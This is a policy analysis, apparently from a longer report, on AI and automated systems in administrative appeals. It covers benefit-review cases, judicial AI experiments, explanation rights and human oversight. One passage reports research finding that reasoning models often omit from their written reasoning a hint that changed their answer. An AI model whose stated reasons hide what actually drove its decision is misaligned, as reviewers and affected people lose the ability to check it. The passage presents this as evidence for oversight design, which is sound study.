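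*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with judges in sentencing and uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, because nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, but this standard is easy to meet. If three judges would impose 10, 20 and 30 months, a system that returns 20 matches the average exactly, while the judges miss it by almost seven months on average. The system would score just as well if all three judges were too harsh.

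Models also sometimes disagree with each other. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave models identical cases in which breaking a contract would be profitable. One model advised a breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling models to act as an attorney made some model families advise a breach more often and others less often. A ministry that replaces fifty uneven officials with one model may get consistent decisions, but its choice of supplier will then settle questions on which the officials used to differ. The ministry should make that choice openly, after comparing the models' answers on contested cases.

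### "Judge AI" and its follow-up

Posner and Saran gave a language model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial, which 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The experiment varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same four versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had behaved much like the model.

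Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran leave it to legal philosophy to decide whether this makes GPT-4o a better or a worse judge, although they note that most people would not consider the students qualified to judge. They had the AI model Claude draft a summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), and edited it themselves. The draft suggested that a strict rule-follower could be valuable in some cases, and they added that they doubted there were many.

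Many decisions in benefits administration apply fixed rules. If the statute sets an income limit, a reviewer should give a likeable applicant the same answer as a rude one. The finding that the defendant's character did not sway GPT-4o is more worrying for decisions such as waiving a repayment, where the statute may require the authority to consider hardship. But the experiment does not show how GPT-4o would handle hardship that the law makes relevant, because the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the war crimes appeal.

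The evidence is also thin. With 31 judges and four versions of the case, each version had about eight human decisions. The experiment used only a written file, so it did not test how a judge or a model would handle an oral hearing. It also did not test whether either would notice a planted factual error, such as a mislabelled payment.

A second experiment comes closer to an appeal body's work. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described it. Judges and AI models were asked to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a complex dispute, a question with a right answer. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, whereas the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because models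 learn from the official reasons in published opinions and have little information about how courts really work.

### Insight, software that checks without deciding

An authority can use a machine to look for errors without giving it the power to decide. The SSA has done this for years with Insight. Staff in its appeals office developed the software to flag possible errors in administrative law judges' hearing decisions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). Analysts use Insight to study a decision, then recommend that an adjudicator affirm, modify or reverse it, or send it back.

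The people who write hearing decisions also use Insight. In its list of AI systems, the Social Security Administration (2024) explains that the software reads the free text of a decision together with other case data and alerts the adjudicator to potential problems in real time. The adjudicator can correct the decision before it goes to a colleague or the claimant. A typical problem would be a contradiction, such as a decision that finds a claimant cannot lift more than five kilos but concludes that he could work as a furniture remover. Software can catch this without assessing how much he can lift.

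With this division of labour, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time but does not take away anyone's benefit. If the software misses an error, the claimant is no worse off than before, as long as the adjudicator still reads the whole file.

Software of this kind would not find the error in Ms Novak's case by checking for contradictions, because her refusal is consistent with the false register entry. The ministry could add a flag for every refusal in which a single payment pushed the applicant over the income limit. If the flag picked out 600 of the year's decisions, officials could check those in 300 hours, instead of spending 10,000 hours checking every decision.

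In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) expects AI to help reviewers more generally. Because courts and the public cannot master the technical record, they often check only whether an agency followed the right procedure. AI could explain that record and bring out the assumptions behind a decision at much lower cost. This is an argument for giving human reviewers better tools, whether or not software may also decide cases.

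### Discretion and being heard by a person

Administrative fines show why discretion is difficult to automate. *Umelá inteligencia a správne trestanie* (Hamuľáková and Horvat, 2026) explains that where Slovak law sets a range for a fine, the courts check whether the authority justified the amount. The authority has to weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what consequences it had, and choose a fine that will also deter the offender. Hamuľáková and Horvat doubt that an algorithm working with predefined values would make this assessment for the individual case.

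One proposal is to narrow the law so that it leaves little discretion. AI could draft a fine when a camera or a register establishes the facts beyond doubt and the statute sets an exact sum, but an official would make the final decision. The procedure would not apply to juveniles or people with limited legal capacity. The order would have to state that AI was used, and the accused could file an objection, which would lead to full proceedings before an official of the same authority.

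Hamuľáková and Horvat describe this objection as a way to get a decision from a human instead of an AI, although in their model a human has already decided the case once. This suggests they expect little from the first official. They keep the case with the same authority because it knows most about the offence, so the accused gets a human decision but not a different decision-maker.

Hamuľáková and Horvat also suggest, while calling the idea controversial, that the authority could impose a higher fine after an objection. Suppose the fixed fine is 100 euros, the maximum after an objection is 300, and a driver has a 60% chance of winning. Paying costs her 100 euros. Objecting costs her 120 on average if the authority imposes the maximum whenever she loses, so she may well pay a fine she would probably have defeated. A legislature that regards human review as a safeguard should not discourage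 people from using it, and Hamuľáková and Horvat say the simplest option is to drop the idea.

Other writers defend human judgment without claiming that it is more accurate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. The official who hears Ms Novak's appeal pays rent too, and could one day lose her job and need an allowance. Unlike a program, she therefore has a reason to want a procedure that she would accept as an applicant.

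This argument is weaker when the official's life is less like the appellant's. For example, a citizen who decides asylum claims will never have to file one in the same country. Ms Novak also gains little from human review if the official only reads her file and sends a standard letter. An authority that justifies human review in this way should let appellants speak to the person who decides.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

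A reviewer can check a decision only if the factual and legal reasoning behind it can be reconstructed. According to Pouperová, if the first decision came from a system whose workings nobody can follow, the appeal authority cannot retrace the system's steps to look for an error, so it has to assess the case afresh. This changes the role of the appeal, which Kovač sees as reviewing the lower authority's work rather than redoing it. If the appeal authority also used an opaque system, a court might be the first to examine the case properly.

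Pouperová concludes that software should decide without a human only at first instance. She bases this on Article 22(3) of the GDPR, but that is weak support because the paragraph does not normally apply to public authorities' decisions. Her practical argument about opaque decisions is more convincing.

Language models can write the missing reasons well, but Posner said in his lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

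Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

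In an appeal, the first decision can act as a hint. In the invented test results above, 25 people missed out on a correction because the second system was shown the office's decision. The ministry should read the second system's reasons in those files. If the reasons in Ms Novak's file cover only her income and omit the office's refusal, they leave out what changed the result.

Later work is more encouraging. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints. When a model could use a hint only by working through several steps, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. An AI's stated reasons may therefore deserve more trust for a long calculation than for a quick classification, such as whether a payment counts as salary. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier,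 so an authority has to repeat the test with its own system.

People also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, and Posner describes a gap between how judges justify decisions and how they reach them. But Pouperová points out that writing reasons is part of deciding. Officials sometimes change the outcome they had in mind because they discover, while drafting, that they cannot defend it. A model that reasons before it answers may correct itself in a similar way. An official who signs a draft a model has written skips this step, which is a serious drawback of using models to clear a backlog of written decisions.

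*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) raises a more basic objection. Even if an AI judge always correctly predicted how a good judge would rule, its predictions would come from correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts. Ms Novak might not care about this if she got her 300 euros, but reasons also serve a purpose when she loses. Pouperová connects the duty to give reasons with human dignity, because a person should not be a mere object of public power. A plausible text written to justify a prediction based on correlations hardly respects that.

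### Who answers for the decision

Canadian courts have looked mainly at who signed the decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man challenged the refusal of his work permit because it relied on the output of an AI system. The Federal Court accepted that the decision showed signs of AI input, but held that a visa officer had made and signed it, and that the use of AI was irrelevant to whether it was right. In *Luk* (2024), the court held that using AI does not in itself make a decision procedurally unfair. Pouperová considers the signature too simple a test, because a system that prepares a decision can largely determine the outcome.

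If an officer only signed the decision, he cannot tell a court why the application failed.

Pouperová also points out that procedural law assumes people exercise an authority's powers. If software decided alone, those powers would in practice pass to the system and its programmers. The problem is greatest for appeal bodies that must be independent or whose members must have particular qualifications. It makes no sense for the law to require legal training and good character of members who do not decide. A board decides by its members' votes, so she considers a fully automated board decision inherently impossible.

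*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. AI might make reasons easier to understand but can make responsibility harder to trace. Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on every AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changes the rule the system applies would require a new procedure.

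*What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint on AI and judicial authority, objects that a human judge remains the same accountable person over time, while a model may have changed or disappeared before the appeal is heard. Version records also answer part of this objection, because if the ministry archives each version, a court can at least find out what the old one would have done. An official can also retire before the court hears the case, and the ministry then has to answer for her. While she is in office, though, her superior can ask her to explain a decision, and she can refuse to sign one she believes is wrong.

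Similarly, Posner would like a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues against a general right to a human decision-maker. He examines four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He would restrict machine decisions where the technology is inadequate, and otherwise give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

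In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match the results. Of the refusals it gives a 90% chance of being correct, 90% should be correct. Huq means more than this, since the right he proposes is also meant to deal with discrimination, privacy and due process.

His proposal compares machines with the officials who actually decide cases, including those who approve or refuse too many. A right to a human decision is worth little to someone whose file reaches a tired, careless reviewer. An authority can also test calibration, and improving it helps people who never appeal.

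However, calibration doesn't tell an appellant whether the decision in her own case was right. If the system correctly gives each of 1,000 refusals a 90% chance of being right, about 100 of them are wrong, and Ms Novak wants to know whether hers is one of them. Pouperová takes the appellant's side in a related debate about explanations. Some writers would tell people only enough to show that a system is correctly calibrated, but she thinks people need enough information to challenge the decision effectively.

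Huq could correctly reply that human reviewers have an error rate too. An AI system that obtained and examined the payslip could also give Ms Novak an individual answer. The objection therefore supports examining her case carefully, but does not show that a human has to do it. The case for a human reviewer rests on the arguments about responsibility and about being judged by someone in a comparable position, which calibration does not address. The right Huq proposes is best suited to first-instance systems whose decisions are open to individual appeal.

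### Which objections better models could remove

| Objection to an AI reviewer | Could a better model remove it? | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| It overlooks errors in the file | Yes | Test it on old cases with known answers |
| It repeats the first system's errors | Partly; it cannot correct a fact that nobody has checked | Run the blind test and collect original documents |
| It disregards circumstances that the law makes relevant | Probably | Compare its answers on pairs of files that differ only in the hardship described |
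| Its reasons do not show what influenced it | Perhaps | Compare its reasons with and without the first decision in the file |
| It changes before a court hears the case | No | Archive every version and its settings |
| The law gives the decision to officials or to a board | No | Comply, or ask parliament to change the law |
| It cannot answer for the result | No | Name an official with the time and power to decide |
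| It could never be in the appellant's position | No | Let the appellant speak to a person |

Authorities should review the first four answers regularly. "Judge AI" used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a ministry that cited its results to reject a current model would be relying on old evidence. The last three objections do not depend on accuracy. Parliament could change who has the legal power to decide, but it would then have to settle who is accountable for the decision.

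### What "safest" means

The claim that a human reviewer is the safest choice can mean that humans make fewer errors, that they make fewer of the same errors as the first system, or that responsibility is clearer.

There is no good evidence that human reviewers generally make fewer errors than AI reviewers, and in Posner's choice-of-law experiment they made more. On questions with a clear answer and a complete file, an authority should expect a good model to do at least as well as its officials.

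The claim about shared errors is more plausible, because an official does not learn from the same training data as the software and can question the register. But the ministry will not know how often she errs, or how closely her errors correlate with the first system's, until it measures both. It can do this by giving the test files to officials who did not help establish the correct answers.

A reviewer can make more errors overall than another and still correct more of the first system's mistakes. The second system in the blind run was wrong in 8% of all cases, and its errors had a correlation of 0.39 with those of the office's system. By the formula used earlier, it would leave 40% of the office's wrong decisions standing. An official who was wrong in 15% of cases, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1, would leave 26%. Now suppose 1,000 people appeal against refusals, 400 of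 which are wrong, and both reviewers perform as they did on the full sample.

| Out of 1,000 appeals | AI system | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals left standing | 160 | 103 |
| Right refusals overturned | 27 | 83 |
| Total errors | 187 | 186 |

The official and the system make almost the same number of errors, but the official wrongly upholds 57 fewer refusals and wrongly grants 56 more allowances. She makes fewer errors in total if more than about 40% of the appealed refusals are wrong, and the system makes fewer if the share is lower. An authority that calls one reviewer safer should say which kind of error it cares more about avoiding.

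The claim about responsibility is the best supported because it does not depend on error rates. A named official can explain to Ms Novak, to her superior and to a court why she dismissed the appeal, and she can correct the decision if the explanation fails. She can do both only if she has read the file and formed her own view.

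## Making human review effective

A named official can answer for a decision only if she has checked it, and automated systems often give her too little information to do so. The ministry might receive only one page about Ms Novak's refusal, stating that her income exceeds the limit. The official cannot tell from that page that the system counted a leave payment as salary.

### The review file

Suppose the income limit is 1,200 euros a month, Ms Novak earns 1,050 and the leave payment was 400. The reviewer needs the application, the original documents and a record of what the system did with them.

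| Part of the record | In Ms Novak's case | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Wages of 1,050 euros, and 400 euros that the income register labels as salary | Compare each entry with the payslips |
| System version | The version the office ran on 4 March | Find out whether an update changed how the system treats such payments |
| Rule or score | Add up all payments from employers and refuse above 1,200 euros | Compare the rule with the statute |
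| Logs | The system read the register at 9.14 and refused at 9.15; no official opened the file | Establish whether a human decided |
| Reasons for this case | The system counted 1,450 euros, including 400 from a former employer | See which payment to ask about |

The saved input data must be a copy of what the system read on the day of the decision. If an employer corrects the register in April and the reviewer looks at it in May, she will find the right entry and no explanation for the refusal. To test whether the record is complete, she can have a technician run the archived version of the system on the saved data. If the system is rule-based, a different result means that something is missing from the record.

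Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that a review needs records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions, because many problems start outside the model. For example, a designer may have assumed that every payment from an employer is salary. People often don't record such assumptions because they don't expect them to matter, a problem Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". An authority can keep one set of these records for each version of the system and refer to it in every file.

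Cobbe and colleagues also warn that too much information can hide what matters. A reviewer with a few hours for an appeal cannot use 2,000 pages of logs. The file should open with the reasons for the decision in that case and show where to find the record behind each figure.

### Szot's Algorithm Card and the burden of proof

In *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, Szot (2025) proposes a minimum standard of "algorithmic justification" for Poland. The authority would put an "Algorithm Card" in the case file, stating the system's purpose, input data, version number, the outline of its logic, and basic quality measures such as the error rate. A checklist would add the information each reader needs. The person concerned should learn which factors most influenced the result, while a court also needs the quality measures and information on possible biases.

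Szot thinks existing Polish law can support much of this. If a decision relies on an algorithm's output as a fact, the output is evidence, and nobody can weigh it without knowing how the system produced it. He would still amend the code to require a card whenever a decision relies on a high-risk system under the AI Act. Even without an amendment, he wants courts to treat missing documentation as a significant procedural flaw. In 2023, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the government bodies it examined lacked full technical documentation of their algorithms and lacked ways to verify that the algorithms worked correctly.

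The burden of proof determines who loses when a fact remains unproven. If an authority keeps its system opaque, the burden in practice falls on the appellant, who has to show an error in a process she cannot see. Szot would place the burden on the authority, which would have to show that it used the system lawfully, that the system suited the case, and that the system works reliably and without discrimination. The more complex and automated the process, the more the authority would have to show.

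Ms Novak would still have to send in her payslip if nobody else had a copy, but she would not have to prove how the program classified the payment. If the office could not explain the classification, the ministry could not rely on the program's income figure.

Szot expects judges to ask whether the authority had good reason to use the tool, whether the data were correct and complete, and whether the decision followed logically from the output. Szot does not expect them to examine code. A judge could resolve much of Ms Novak's case by asking what the program would have decided without the 400 euros.

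The card describes a system, so the same card would accompany all of the housing office's 20,000 decisions. Ms Novak would learn nothing about her own payment from an error rate of 2%, and one sentence about her income would help her more. The proposed amendment also leaves a gap, because the AI Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, and much of the software that decides benefit claims works this way. A legislature that adopts Szot's idea should make the duty depend on how the decision affects the person, not on the type of software.

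### The right to an explanation after C-203/22

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her as a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency had arrived at this rating. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

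The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not understand the result from either. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

The housing office could do this in one sentence, by telling Ms Novak that without the payment of 400 euros, the system would have counted an income of 1,050 euros and granted the allowance. She would then know what to contest, and the reviewer would know which document to ask for.

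The Court also held that a company that claims its method is a trade secret must disclose the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This matters to authorities that buy their software. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how a program had calculated a rent subsidy because the program was an outside supplier's intellectual property. Authorities should therefore make sure the contract gives them the right to explain individual results.

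The right of access also applies to public authorities, although national law can restrict it. The right may still apply when an official confirms the result. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. As with human intervention, the answer may arrive after the appeal deadline, so the explanation will help Ms Novak most if the office includes it in the refusal.

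### What judges received in Szeged

For *Automation in Action*, Csatlós (2025) read court files from 2023 and 2024 in Szeged, Hungary, to find out what happens when people challenge automated decisions. The systems were rule-based and did not involve AI. She selected examples from one court, so her study cannot show how often such decisions are wrong, but she could follow individual cases from the first decision to the end.

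In one case, a parent lost a childcare benefit. The automated decision named the child, listed several events that end the entitlement and stated that the condition "indicated above" applied, without identifying which one. The parent knew of no change in the family's situation and sued. The court learned only from the authority's defence that the benefit had ended because the disabled child had turned ten. By then, the judges could not change the outcome. The parent might have qualified for other support, and one clear sentence in the decision could have prompted the parent to apply for it months earlier.

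In the voter registration cases, software often rejected applications because the spelling of a name or birthplace did not match the register, for instance where a town had an older Hungarian name. Applicants could have sent in a corrected form, but many discovered the mistake only in court, after the election deadline. They also bore the burden of proof without having been told what was wrong. The judges could usually only confirm that the software had followed the rules.

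Csatlós found only one automated decision that was overturned, and a county office corrected it without a judgment. The system had denied a patient money for a journey by private transport because its data showed that the patient could use public transport. After the patient sent a medical certificate to the contrary, the county office contacted the healthcare provider, corrected the data and granted the money. Ms Novak also needs a reviewer who will check her record with its source.

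Hungarian courts have repeatedly held that neither the authority's defence nor the judgment can supply reasons missing from the decision. Csatlós concludes that a decision without adequate reasons is unfit for review, and that the authority must repeat the procedure. This is right in principle, but repeating the procedure makes the affected person wait again. An appeal body that can decide the case itself should therefore demand the missing record immediately and then decide the case from the original documents.

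Hungarian law lets people ask for full proceedings after an automatic decision. In *Challenges of Automated Decisions*, Csatlós (2024) reports that none of the decisions she examined mentioned this option, and that people did not use it.

### How well people check machines

A reviewer who has a complete file may still not review it carefully. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills and other policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others rely on officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind all these policies that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

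Automation bias can lead a reviewer to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or to follow the software even when a payslip in the file contradicts it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the result. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate.

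People who override a machine's advice may make the outcome worse. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk assessments that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which led to more detention. A high override rate therefore does not prove that review is good.

Explanations don't reliably help either. In some of the studies Green cites, they made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Appellants and courts need the card Szot proposes to challenge a system, but an official who reads the system's explanation first may find it harder to see an error, so the order in which she reads the file matters.

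Green also objects that oversight rules can shift blame from the managers who chose a system to junior officials who have little power over it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned human oversight work, and to obtain approval after public review before using either.

From 2014, software at Polish job centres used interview answers to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.58% of cases, probably in part because they were short of time and feared having to justify a change to a superior. This figure alone does not show how many profiles were wrong. If 5% had been wrong and every change had been correct, the clerks would have fixed about 12% of the errors. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal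 had objected to its legal basis.

Other research is more favourable to human reviewers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, even in the third experiment, where the participants were civil servants. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whichever source it was attributed to. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefit scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

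These results are evidence against the idea that officials trust a machine just because it is a machine. They do not show that officials notice wrong advice, since people can also defer too much to human experts.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Besides the score, they had information from the call and the family's records.

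The same paper cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on software, while having to answer to others reduced it. An authority can therefore give reviewers the original documents, enough time and a duty to explain their conclusions. Most of these studies used scores, alerts or facial matches. A fluent draft decision from a language model may be more persuasive than a number, so an authority that uses such drafts should test how its own reviewers respond to them.

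Green writes mainly about people who supervise a system while it makes decisions. A person hearing an appeal has an advantage over them, because the appellant has usually said which parts of the decision to check.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

The Australian government deliberately took away aged-care assessors' power to correct an algorithm's result. The Support at Home programme pays for help that lets older people stay in their homes. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Two algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority in the queue. The method for setting the funding level is "rules-based", according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

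Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* explains that assessors are not allowed to replace the software's result, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. They still help prepare the support plan, within the limits the software has set. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the eight funding levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. An error of one level can cost a person 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year. The tool combines 11 tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of applicants, though not every error would change the funding level. There is no public evidence that anyone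 compared the tool's results with the care people turned out to need.

The government removed the override, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent results for thousands of people. Consistency is a legitimate aim, but an algorithm can be consistently wrong, for example by underestimating dementia. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, and by July the reported number was 834. Many appellants did not know how the tool had arrived at their score, which made it hard for them to say what was wrong with the score.

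Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about the federal administration. On 26 October 2026, he published a report calling the department's administration of the system unreasonable. In his view, a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, but he called for an independent evaluation. He also recommended changing the law so that assessors can substitute their own decision.

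An override would not be enough on its own. The department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Green's evidence suggests that unqualified or hurried assessors could replace the algorithm's errors with their own. Anderson also doubted that it was enough to let assessors refer wrong results to the department, under a procedure announced in July.

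The government has since promised another route, a review for exceptional circumstances, which should begin in January 2027 according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). This may not help someone whose assessment contains an ordinary mistake, depending on how the department defines "exceptional". The government also expects to release the results of an independent review of the assessments in the first half of 2027.

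In November 2026, a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on the programme, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that the Senate has already passed a bill to allow overrides and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The petition is a partisan source on the bill's status, but the committee is unlikely to have asked for an immediate change if the law had already allowed overrides.

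### A Quebec award and the rule against delegation

A reviewer with the power to decide can still let AI make the decision. An arbitrator in Quebec issued an award with AI-drafted reasons that cited nonexistent sources, and the award was later set aside. Arbitrators are private individuals appointed to settle disputes, so this was not an administrative decision, but an official who signs an AI draft can make the same mistake.

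The arbitrator could have found the invented sources by trying to open them. More seriously, if nobody had read the sources the award relied on, the parties could not know whether the arbitrator had reached the conclusion or merely adopted it from a draft. The same problem can go unnoticed when a draft cites only real sources. Checking citations is essential, but it doesn't show that a human decided the case.

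Under the old legal rule *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"), someone entrusted with a decision by a statute or an appointment may not pass it on without permission. Otherwise, the legislature's or the parties' choice of decision-maker would mean little.

The rule allows a clerk to collect documents, look up case law and correct the language of a decision. Software may do this too, if somebody checks its work. The person appointed to make the decision must still weigh the evidence and choose the outcome personally.

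The official at the ministry is getting help when she asks a program to list every payslip in Ms Novak's file, but if she asks it whether the leave payment counts as income and copies the answer, she has handed over the decision. Drafting is harder to classify. If she has already decided to grant the allowance and noted why, a program that turns her notes into a letter does not decide anything. But if she requests a draft to see whether it grants the allowance, the program has probably made the decision, even if she rewrites half of the sentences.

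The rule does not stand in the way if a statute lets software decide the appeal itself.

### The review step by step

The ministry can have the official form her own view before she sees the system's. The times in this table are invented and add up to three hours for an average appeal.

| Step | Minutes | In Ms Novak's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence | 50 | Application, payslips, saved register entry and letter of appeal |
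| Hear the person | 30 | Ask what the 400 euros were for |
| Decide | 20 | Regular income is 1,050 euros, so she qualifies |
| Compare with the AI output | 20 | The system counted 400 euros more because of the register's label |
| Write the reasons | 60 | Explain why a one-off payment does not count |

**Reading the evidence.** A clerk should separate the documents from the system's output before the official opens the file. The clerk can hold back the score, the summary and any draft. The official will still know that the office refused the allowance, because Ms Novak has appealed, and her letter may quote the grounds.

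A telephone call is often enough to hear the person's account. The official should ask an open question, such as what the payment was for, and record the answer. If she reads out the system's finding and asks whether it is correct, she is likely to get only a yes or no and may miss facts the system did not take into account. If the employer later contradicts Ms Novak, the official must give her a chance to respond.

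Before opening the system's output, the official decides the case and records the outcome, the facts and provision it depends on, and the time. The note can be short, but she cannot change it later without leaving a trace.

The official compares her decision with the system's. If they differ, she looks for the fact or rule that explains the difference. She should change her decision only if she can name a document or provision she overlooked. She should also check decisions that match, because she may have relied on the same false register entry as the system.

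In her written reasons, the official answers each point in the appeal, names the documents she relied on and explains any departure from the system's result. If she uses software to improve the wording, she keeps her own version in the file and opens every source that the final text cites.

Research on how people defer to advice supports giving reviewers the documents before the AI output, but a ministry should still test this order. It can take closed cases with known answers and give half of its reviewers the documents first and the other half the AI output first. If both groups find the same share of errors, separating the documents from the output is not worth the clerk's time.

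### Staffing for 400 appeals a month

If the ministry receives 400 appeals a month and each takes three hours, the work comes to 1,200 hours. A reviewer with 150 hours a month for appeals can decide 50, so the ministry needs eight reviewers. If leave, illness and training reduce the average to 125 hours, it needs ten.

With four reviewers, the ministry has 600 hours, or one and a half hours for each appeal. Reading the evidence and writing the reasons alone take 110 minutes. The reviewers would have to drop the call to Ms Novak and the comparison, and save another 40 minutes. The obvious way to save that time is to start from the AI's draft.

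If the four reviewers spent three hours on each appeal, they would decide 200 appeals a month and leave another 200 waiting. After two months, the backlog would be 400, and a new appeal would wait two months before anyone opened it. Slovenian law requires the appeal to be decided within those two months.

Some appeals need less than three hours and others need more. The ministry might have 250 simple appeals that take 90 minutes each and 150 difficult ones that take five and a half hours each. The total is still 1,200 hours, but a reviewer who has to finish every case in three hours will rush the difficult ones.

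The number of appeals also depends on the software. If an update causes wrongful refusals that lead to another 100 appeals a month, the ministry needs two more reviewers, and withdrawing the update would be cheaper than hiring them. Whoever plans staffing should therefore hear about changes to the system before the office installs them.

If a ministry funds four posts for the work of eight, it should not blame the reviewers for the errors they miss.

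### Warning signs

Somebody who judges whether reviews are working cannot repeat them all. Some signs justify a closer look, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no reversals | Most first decisions are right | Have two officials decide a random sample afresh |
| Reasons that copy the system's wording | The cases really are alike | Look for facts that only the appellant supplied |
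| Decisions within minutes | The appeals were late or withdrawn | Compare the time of the decision with the times when the reviewer opened the documents |
| Hardly any contact with appellants | The disputes concern only the law | Count the disputed facts that nobody asked about |
| A reviewer's first view always matches the AI output | Both are usually right | Find out which one she recorded or opened first |
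| Courts overturn many dismissals | Stronger cases go to court | See whether the decisive document was already in the file |

A low reversal rate is informative only when compared with the error rate of the original decisions. Suppose reviewers overturn two of the 400 refusals appealed in a month, or 0.5%. If two officials then examine a random sample of those refusals from scratch and find that 10% were wrong, about 40 of the 400 appeals should have succeeded, and the reviewers corrected at most two of those errors.

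The ministry can also mix closed cases into the reviewers' work, for example 30 with a known error and 30 without one. If the reviewers find 12 of the 30 errors, their measured success rate is 40%, and the true rate probably lies between about 25% and 60%. The ministry can use the cases without an error to measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. The reviewers should know that the ministry runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

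Some official guidance suggests that a reviewer who hardly ever disagrees with a system isn't really deciding. This is a fair suspicion, but the ministry should not set a quota for reversals. If reviewers had to overturn 5% of refusals and only 2% were wrong, they would have to grant allowances to people who do not qualify.

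## Correcting final decisions when the system was wrong

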